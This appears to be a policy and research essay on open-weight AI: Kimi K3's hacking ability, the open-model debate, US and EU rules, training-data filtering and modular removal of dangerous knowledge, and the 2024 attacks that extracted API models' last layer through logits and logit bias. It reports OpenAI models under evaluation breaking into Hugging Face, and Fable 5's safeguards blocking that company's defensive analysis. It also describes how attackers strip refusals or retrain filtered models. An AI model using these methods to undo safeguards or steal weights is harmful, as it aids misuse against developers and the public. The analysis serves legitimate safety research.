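The access argument is right about price, but most organizations will pay another company to run a model as large as Kimi K3. Even at four bits per parameter, a heavily compressed format, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1,400 gigabytes, so just holding the weights would take 18 Nvidia H100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Those organizations can still choose among competing hosts, which is an advantage over a closed model with one supplier. The hardware requirement also limits misuse a little, since a criminal would probably have to rent the processors from a company that could notice.

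Anthropic's customers had recently experienced what the signatories mean by a single point of failure. Earlier in the summer, the White House raised a security vulnerability and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the episode led to export controls that took the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. A business that had downloaded an open model could have kept using it throughout. The letter has the better evidence on this point, and Amodei doesn't help his case by not addressing it.

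The scrutiny argument depends on a comparison with open-source software, where thousands of people can read the code and anyone who finds a fault can propose a repair. Researchers can experiment on weights, but nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. Finding a weakness also does not remove it from copies already in circulation. Software users benefit from installing a security update, but someone who wants a model without safeguards has every reason to keep the old version. So openness probably helps people discover weaknesses more than it helps them get a fix adopted.

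### What they disagree about

Neither side wants to ban open-weight models. Amodei writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian state will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression, which it could do without releasing the weights. His second fear is misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks. He accepts that open weights make misuse harder to prevent, but points out that banning American businesses from using the models would not stop the people he worries about.

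Amodei proposes stricter controls on advanced chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The signatories also want targeted legal measures against unlawful copying from closed models, so they and Amodei differ most over testing. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which suggests acting after something has gone wrong, or at least after someone has shown that it could. Amodei wants testing before release because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards.

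Amodei's proposal leaves open whether a developer may publish an open model if a test finds that it has dangerous capabilities and no reliable way to contain them. He says only that testing should settle whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. Alexander notices the same gap and points out that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A mandatory test would be little more than a published warning unless it could stop a release, in which case it would amount to a ban on some open models, though one based on evidence about each. Amodei acknowledges that such a test would also have to bind Chinese developers, and he thinks some cooperation is possible on biological weapons because China would be in danger too.

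### Commercial interests

Both sides would profit from the policies they support. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* explains that open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips beyond the few companies that train the largest models. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that run open models, and smaller signatories such as Together AI and Fireworks AI specialize in hosting them. DoorDash, a delivery company that also signed, already uses Chinese open models.

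Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to go public. Cheap open models threaten its prices, and chip controls would slow some of its strongest competitors. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too, but if a closed model fails a test, its developer can add stronger filters and keep selling it, which the developer of an open model can't do.

These interests do not predict everyone's position. OpenAI and Google also earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, yet Axios reports that both signed the letter over the weekend after it came out, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer that had not. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open models, even though it would have protected his company from competition. But signing did not commit OpenAI or Google to releasing anything, and Anthropic risked little by opposing a ban that so much of the industry also opposed.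 The arguments have to be judged on their evidence, and the disputed claim about attackers and defenders needs the most evidence.

### Attackers and defenders in software

The best evidence for the signatories' position comes from the week they wrote. In July, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5. The model's safeguards interfered because they could not identify the work as defensive. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly", as Formosa Deportiva relays.

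This was a real emergency in which a closed model's safeguards blocked a defender and an open model did the work instead. The attackers were also closed models, which their developer had failed to contain, and this supports the signatories' point that closed systems are not safe by default. However, the account comes from Hugging Face, which signed the letter and whose business depends on open models. GLM-5.2 was also useful because it did not distinguish attackers from defenders, so it would have been just as useful to an intruder.

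The case also weakens the signatories' claim that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. GLM-5.2 scored about a third as high as the leading US models at building exploits, but it was good enough to analyse what the intruders had done. A provider of closed models could meet much of defenders' need by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. That would help large companies that apply early, but a small firm that had never needed such access would find out that it did during an attack, as Hugging Face did.

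Software defenders generally have a large advantage because the maker can repair a known flaw for everyone, and can use the same models as attackers to find flaws first. This is partly why Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models low for the automated search for flaws. But the advantage depends on people installing the repair. The network that Kimi K3 took over was small and weakly defended, and organizations with such networks are the least likely to update promptly or run an AI model for defense. If attackers and defenders both get better models, small organizations such as a local dentist's office could become more exposed even as widely used software such as Google's browser becomes safer.

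Most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models, according to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from a British defence think tank. Its examples include a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT. OpenAI, which disrupted the network in July, could find it because the company hosts ChatGPT. Fewer cases involving open models are documented partly because nobody monitors a model running on a criminal's own computer.

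### Attackers and defenders in biology

The signatories' argument about defence covers only cybersecurity, and Amodei's main counterexample is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did in Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. A software fix can reach a billion devices overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and injected into each person. Giving everyone the same model does not shorten these steps much, because most of the delay is in physical work.

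The argument is sound if a model can do what Amodei describes, but the published evidence on open models is less alarming. For example, OpenAI's altered gpt-oss fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. But gpt-oss was a much smaller model from a year earlier, and the joint government test of Kimi K3 did not cover biology.

Alexander at Astral Codex Ten takes the threat seriously but opposes acting in advance. He argues that most bioterrorists have been very bad at it, noting that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. Familiar agents such as anthrax and ricin do not spread from person to person as pandemic diseases do. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would come first and panic governments into banning open models. He raises the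 main objection himself: attempts are so rare and AI progress so fast that no small attack may occur in time. He answers that AI would also make attempts more frequent, and that a wave of hacking would alarm governments anyway.

Waiting for a first attack before banning new releases carries another risk, because the ban would leave already published models on thousands of computers. It would still come in time if those models were only slightly helpful to attackers, but not if one of them could already enable a much worse attack that nobody had yet managed to carry out. Waiting is therefore reasonable for hacking, where the damage is mostly financial and people can rebuild their systems. It is much riskier in biology, where a test before release would be more valuable.

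### Washington's exemption for open models

American policy already favoured open weights before Kimi K3. The 2024 NTIA report, written under President Biden, found too little evidence to justify restricting them and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. President Trump's administration went further in July 2025 by including a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI in its AI Action Plan, as the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* describes.

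In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on catastrophic risks from AI, and officials drew up a voluntary scheme for checking advanced models for cyber risks. In early August, three people familiar with the plan told POLITICO that the scheme would not apply to open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). About a week earlier, Amodei had written that there was close to a consensus on testing open and closed models alike.

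One justification for the exemption is that open models do not yet match the best closed ones, which the Kimi K3 results confirm. But an exemption on those grounds should end once open models catch up, and a lag of four to seven months suggests that they will fairly soon reach the level at which the government now checks closed models. The exemption also matters less than it might seem to, because the scheme is voluntary. CAISI tested Kimi K3 before the scheme existed and can presumably test other open models once they are online. Under the exemption, though, there is no agreed occasion for testing them before their weights are public.

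Congress also took up a bill with a similar purpose, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which was introduced on 27 August as H.R. 10152, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)*. It would direct the Commerce Department to promote American open models and identify what prevents companies from adopting them. The department would also have to assess models from foreign adversaries for censorship, security flaws, weak safeguards and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and publish comparisons with American models. A House subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), but it still needed approval from the full committee and both chambers. As the sponsor's office describes it, the bill doesn't require a comparable assessment of whether American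 open models help with weapons, although an attacker could use those models too.

### The European exemption and its limit

The European Union's AI Act also has lighter rules for open models. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Developers are exempt from these duties if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on the model's architecture and use. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

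The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in training at

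6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the limit. The total number of parameters doesn't settle the matter, since many large models use only a small part of their weights for any one token. For an open model, some of these duties are also awkward to apply. Protecting weights against theft makes little sense once anyone can download them, and a developer can report an incident only if it hears about it.

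The European rule is closer to Amodei's position than the American exemption is, because it subjects the strongest open models to testing. A threshold in computing power is easy to check in advance but only loosely related to danger. It becomes less reliable as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, including through distillation.

### Chinese models in American companies

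From April 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated a narrower issue, the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies. They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). In July they wrote to DoorDash. The chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, also asked whether American cyber defenders had to choose between US models that the Homeland Security Committee called "expensive or restricted" and Chinese models it called "cheap, capable", a choice close to the one Hugging Face faced.

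The committees' report came out on 20 November. Airbnb had used Alibaba's models in customer support, Anysphere had built its main model on one of Moonshot's, and DoorDash had approved several Chinese model families, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. All three companies told the committees that they choose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API, but the committees did not calculate the cost to a company of running an open model itself.

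The report also cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. In August, 60% of the token requests it received from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that this figure could greatly understate actual use, because it omits models that companies run on their own machines. But it also omits what companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenRouter's users are probably looking for low prices. The figure is good evidence that Chinese models are popular with those users, but weak evidence about the economy as a whole.

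Garbarino and Moolenaar made 12 recommendations, including prohibiting Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and giving American developers of open models more computing power. Uren likes the idea of building up an American alternative but finds their account of the security risks vague. The committees warn that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models, but Uren thinks this is true of any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it already treats the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

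A ban in government systems would guard against sabotage and dependence on a rival state. It would not stop a criminal from downloading the same weights, and a stronger American open model would be as useful to that criminal as a Chinese one. The risk of misuse depends on what a model can do and what its developer has done to limit it. In October, Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

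On 24 November, the White House restated its "strong support" for open-weight models. It was also considering whether to require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, had asked Congress to keep such models available. By then the administration was treating an open model's country of origin as a possible reason to regulate it, while its scheme for checking dangerous capabilities still excluded open models.

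## Deep Ignorance and Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing dangerous material from training

Attackers can quickly remove the refusals from an open-weight model because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. If the developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data, an attacker must teach the model the subject. That should be harder than removing a refusal, so filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that might still work after the weights are released.

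*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on biology by training small models from scratch with and without the sensitive material. The team came mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. In 2026 Moonshot applied a version of the idea to hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model about 400 times as large.

### A filter for biology

Training data for language models can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so checking each one carefully takes a lot of compute. O'Brien and colleagues used a fast filter followed by a better one. They first had the language model Llama 3.3 70B list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to weapons. A text search then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. About 92% of documents had fewer and went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained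 on about 198,000 labelled documents, checked the rest and removed those it classified as being about the target subject.

Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About two thirds of that went into using Llama to prepare the filter, an amount that need not grow with the size of the model.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The team used WMDP-Bio, a public test with four options per question, to measure what the models had learned. Its questions are harmless but cover subjects close to weapons work, such as virology and genetic engineering. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second version that presents each option to the model separately and takes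 the one it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its answer.

| Training data | Biology, options shown together | Biology, options scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Filtered by word list alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Filtered by word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

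Guessing would give 25% on either biology test. The filtered models scored about that when they could not compare the answer options and well above it when they could, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. Their general scores hardly changed. Each row describes a single trained model, so the small differences in the last two columns may be due to chance.

However, these were weak models. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio, and it was not competitive with other open models of its size. A larger model might learn the subject from the few documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues list this as an unresolved problem.

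### Teaching the subject back

The team then tried to undo their own safeguard by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The training ran for about 10,000 steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted this training throughout.

A comparison with another method, circuit breaking, supports the explanation that the filtered models lacked the knowledge and weren't just hiding it. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its hidden states whenever the text concerns a forbidden subject. It did about as well as filtering on the biology tests at first, but further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology quickly undid the effect, even though those articles could not have taught the model the biology needed for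 the tests. The same training left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the sensitive documents with errors and adding these versions to the last phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even incorrect text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

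Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier research, but not for a determined attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss had a seven-figure budget, which would pay for thousands of such runs at typical rental prices. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power would be little obstacle, but expect good training text to be harder to get, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. A group with a seven-figure budget could afford that too, and some of the sensitive documents in the experiment were published research papers. Filtering therefore looks like a serious obstacle for an individual but only a delay for a well-funded group.

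### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Filtering had removed facts from the weights, but the models could still use facts in the prompt. A search tool can add those facts automatically.

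O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper with a search tool could read it without a model. This is a good answer for an expert, but a novice might still benefit from a model that explains the paper or combines it with others. Their test, which used questions about one abstract at a time, didn't measure that benefit.

Circuit breaking helped with this problem by disrupting the model's answers even when the abstract was in the prompt. Models with both defences withstood a wider range of attacks than models with either alone. But no model withstood an attacker who first retrained it and then supplied the abstracts, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can do both.

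### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that, during development, Moonshot found text about cybersecurity and exercises in finding software flaws in both mid-training, a late phase that uses more specialized text, and reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed this material from both but kept the general programming exercises.

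Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the model with a similar version trained without the removals. In the company's internal test, a model has to find and exploit flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives most of the scores, and the Chinese news site ITHome gives the score for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

| Model | Moonshot's internal cyber test |
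|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

The released model gained 47.7 points over Kimi K3, and it would have gained 57.2 without the removals. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

Even that reduction is uncertain. All five scores match multiples of 1/21 to one decimal place, which suggests that the test has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that number. If it has 21, the released model solved 17 and the other version 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

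Moonshot AI's removals also differ from those in *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered the data from the start of training. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, and Kimi K3 could already take over a small, weakly defended network. Moonshot therefore seems to have withheld further practice from a model that already had some of the skill. This makes the biology results in *Deep Ignorance* weak evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro would resist retraining.

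### A limit set by other models

Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express. The "frontier" could mean the best open model. In that case, removing the dangerous material made a difference, because the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's test and the released version did not. But on that reading, the limit rises whenever another company publishes a more capable open model, as OpenAI's baseline for gpt-oss does.

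If the frontier includes closed models, the aim is easier to meet. In Moonshot's published ExploitBench figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7%, while three leading closed models scored between 83% and 100%. The British and American governments' score for Kimi K3 on the same benchmark came from separate tests, possibly with different settings, so comparing it with K3.1 Pro's score can't show how much Moonshot's models improved.

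Moonshot may also have had a legal motive. In the week before the announcement, China proposed rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools for finding software flaws. The rules were still a draft, and it isn't clear that they would apply to a general-purpose model.

Nobody had independently checked Moonshot's cyber scores when the company announced the model, and no outside group appears to have published a cyber test in the weeks after the weights came out. ITHome reports one outside ranking, Agent Arena, which estimates how well models handle real users' tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open models and 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. This suggests that the removals did little harm to the model's general usefulness, but the ranking doesn't measure hacking ability.

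A more informative experiment would be to train the released model on hacking exercises and count how many it needs to catch up with the unfiltered version. If a few dozen are enough, the filtering achieved little. Outsiders with enough hardware can now do this training, but only Moonshot has the unfiltered version for comparison.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. A model can't work out from general biology which mutations researchers observed in a particular virus, so it won't know them if the filter removes the papers that report them. But filtering has not reliably prevented behaviour such as writing abusive text, which requires no rare facts.

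Hacking is mostly a skill, and it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Suppose a program copies a user's name into a space for 64 characters without checking its length. A model that reviews code has to detect this flaw in order to fix it, and an attacker's model has to detect it too. To exploit the flaw, the attacker's model must then write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again, as a programming assistant does. A developer could remove every document about exploits and still teach most of the skill through debugging exercises. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score more than doubled after training that left out the hacking exercises Moonshot had identified, which is consistent with this account. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also weakening defence.

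An attacker can also restore hacking skills more easily than biology skills. A computer can check whether an exploit worked, so someone can train a model by trial and error without collecting any text about hacking. In biology, the equivalent feedback comes from laboratory experiments, which are slow and expensive. Trial and error doesn't guarantee success, though, and OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss brought little improvement.

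The evidence for biology is also mixed. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI found its own filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, and cite work in which filtering failed for narrower scientific topics. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to tell why some attempts succeed and others fail.

### Modules that a developer can delete

A developer who filters training data has to decide before training what the model will not learn, and has to train again to get a version with different omissions. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes avoiding this by training one model with parts that the developer can remove later. The team, from Anthropic and the software company AE Studio, calls the method GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

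Every layer of a language model contains a large block of weights that processes each token's hidden state separately. GRAM keeps this block as a shared core and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. The output of the combined block is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + …

where h_in is the incoming hidden state, each E is the computation that the core or a module performs on it, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

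During training, ordinary text updates the core. Text labelled as virology passes through both the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but in the team's main experiment it updated the rest of the model only half the time. As a result, most of what the model learns specifically about virology ends up in the module. For some batches of ordinary text, the team also switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can set m to 0 for the virology module, or delete the module before publishing the weights.

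Roland and colleagues measure the result with a compute ratio. If a model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training, its ratio for virology is 0.6. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects that the developer keeps and as low as possible for the others. In practice it stays above zero, partly because general knowledge of language helps a model predict any text.

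The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. By switching modules on and off, the team came close to matching five separately filtered models while training only one. They repeated the comparison with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods removed subjects more effectively in larger models. This is encouraging for filtering in general, although they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

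That comparison assumed that every document had the correct label. With only half of the data labelled, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, while filtering's was 0.85. A filtered model learns from the sensitive documents that the filter misses. In GRAM, a module already specialized in virology seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. This could be a large advantage in practice, since any real filter makes mistakes.

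The evidence that GRAM can resist an attacker is much weaker. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on about 0.5 million tokens per subject, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM held up about as well as filtering, but the team expects that a larger effort would partly restore the missing abilities under either method. Their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, so the experiment shows that deleting a module makes a model worse at predicting such papers, but not that it makes the model worse at breaking into computers. They acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. They also have not tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

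### What researchers and defenders lose

Filtering takes the same knowledge from legitimate users as from attackers. For example, WMDP-Bio includes questions about viruses that carry genes into cells, which matter for gene therapy as well as for weapons. The word list alone removed over 8% of the documents from the main phase of training, many of them harmless. In the last phase, adding the classifier cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. A biologist can make up for some of the missing knowledge by putting papers in the prompt or retraining the model on them. An attacker would use the same methods, so a safeguard that blocked those methods would also make the model less useful to scientists.

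Moonshot itself argues that open models help more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital using Kimi K3.1 Pro for this would probably find somewhat fewer flaws than with the unfiltered version. Both the hospital and an attacker could switch to DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on Moonshot's test. As long as a comparable open model without such removals exists, one company's filtering does little to hinder or protect defenders.

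Modules would let a developer publish the core of a model and offer the complete version on its own servers to approved users. With four modules, a single training run gives 16 combinations, so a security company could use the cybersecurity module without the virology one. The company would get the full cybersecurity ability, but with the usual drawbacks of a closed model.

Researchers who study how models store dangerous knowledge would lose the most, because they need the weights that contain it. O'Brien and colleagues published both filtered and unfiltered models so that others could compare their internals. This was reasonable because even the unfiltered models were weak. A cautious developer would keep the unfiltered version of a much more capable model private, and outsiders could study it only through whatever access the developer allowed.

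## The 2024 model-extraction papers and what commercial APIs withhold

Outsiders can study a closed model only through what its developer's API returns. For years, some APIs returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens along with the text. In March 2024, two teams showed that these numbers exposed part of the model itself. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated the size of the hidden states in OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs in response, and OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 returned no log-probabilities.

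### How the outputs reveal the last layer

In the last step before the probabilities, a language model computes

z = Wh

where h is the final hidden state, a list of d numbers, and z is the list of logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. W is a table of weights with one row of d numbers per token. To get a token's logit, the program multiplies each number in h by the matching number in the token's row and adds up the results. The vocabulary is much larger than d, which engineers call the model's width. The smallest LLaMA has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

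Suppose a toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. For the first prompt below, it assigns Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne logits of 4, 3 and 1.

| Token | Row of W | Logit for prompt 1, h = (4, 3) | Logit for prompt 2, h = (1, 2) | Logit for prompt 3, h = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | (1, 0) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Sydney | (0, 1) | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Melbourne | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 3 |
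| Perth | (1, −2) | −2 | −3 | 4 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can work out that the third column equals the first minus twice the second. For Perth, the calculation is −2 − 2 × (−3) = 4. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, because the model computes all four logits from two numbers. The outsider can conclude that the width is 2.

The same reasoning works at any size. If the columns of a table H are the hidden states for n prompts, the table of all the logits is Q = WH. The rank of a table is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. The rank of Q cannot be larger than d, and with more than d varied prompts it normally equals d.

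The logits also reveal much of W. In the toy model, the first two columns of logits equal W multiplied by a 2 × 2 table of the two hidden states. The outsider doesn't know the four numbers in that table, so they can determine W only up to those four unknowns. In a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, W has about 410 million numbers and the unknown table has about 17 million, or 4% as many. Carlini and colleagues prove that an attacker cannot fully resolve this ambiguity in a standard language model, because different weights can produce exactly the same outputs.

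APIs return log-probabilities instead of logits, but this conceals little, because the conversion subtracts the same number from every logit and leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. OpenAI's API returned only the top five log-probabilities, but it also offered logit bias, a setting that lets customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, for example to block unwanted words. Both teams used it to bring other tokens into the top five, and assembled the complete lists from many queries.

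### What the two teams recovered

Both teams first tested the method on open-weight models, whose true width they could look up. Because computers round numbers, no column is an exact combination of the others, so the teams looked for the point at which further columns added almost nothing new. Carlini and colleagues came within one of the true width for five of six models. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2, they found 757 instead of 768, because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

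They then tested five of OpenAI's closed models with the company's permission.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

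OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the team not to publish the last two. The team recovered W only for ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards.

In February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. Once they had between 4,600 and 4,650 lists, more lists gave no new information. Developers often choose powers of two for a model's width, so the team guessed 4,096 and suggested that errors in some outputs had inflated the measurement. This guess is weaker than the confirmed results because the width of babbage-002 is not a power of two, and a width of 4,608 (nine times 512) would fit the measurement without assuming any errors.

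Width gives only a rough idea of a model's total size, because the total also depends on the number of layers. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo has about 7 billion parameters, since most known models with a width of 4,096 have about that many. They point out that the true total could be much higher if the model uses only some of its weights for each token.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. The method works because the last step consists only of multiplication and addition. The earlier layers also contain operations that don't combine so simply, so the team saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them. The attacks of 2024 were therefore more a warning about APIs than a serious loss for OpenAI. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) considers in theory whether someone could efficiently copy a whole model from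 its answers, but for much simpler kinds of model.

### Defences and their cost to auditors

Carlini and colleagues thought of the attack in 2020 but realized only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs, according to their blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They warned the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024. Both limited customers' ability to use logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query. Anthropic didn't need to change its API because it had never offered logit bias.

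The new limits made the attack more expensive but not impossible, since an attacker can work out the log-probabilities from how the chosen token changes as the bias changes. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering the essential information in W for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $512 with log-probabilities and $16,384 without them. Removing logit bias would have stopped the known attacks, but customers with legitimate uses for it would have lost it too.

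Finlayson and colleagues wanted providers to leave the leak open because customers could use it to check on them. Each model's possible logits form a distinct pattern, fixed by its output matrix W, that can identify the model. If the logits for a prompt change but the pattern stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the pattern changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. These checks would help a researcher who gets different results from the same hosted service in March and June. They could also expose a company that sells someone else's open model as its own, although a little fine-tuning would hide the match.

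The argument for auditing is strong when the provider is careless about announcing updates. It is weaker when the provider wants to mislead, because the provider could add false dimensions to the output, a defence Carlini and colleagues used to make the smallest GPT-2 look 1,024 wide. *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that developers would give up some short-term usefulness to protect information they considered important for their business, and OpenAI and Google did roughly that.

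### What logits reveal about the input

Logits also carry information about the prompt. Finlayson and colleagues cite earlier research that reconstructed hidden prompts from a model's full outputs. A provider that puts confidential instructions before each customer's text therefore has another reason to withhold logits.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) studied this kind of leak using three open models that take images as well as text. They showed the models photographs and computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and required one-word answers to questions such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. They then trained small classifiers to predict other facts about the image, either from the hidden states or from the logits for that word.

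The classifiers could recover almost everything about the scene from the hidden states. With only the logits for "Yes" and "No", they could recover mainly whether the image was blurred or noisy. With more of the logits, they reliably identified the sphere's material and size, which the question had not mentioned, and less reliably identified some properties of other objects in the scene.

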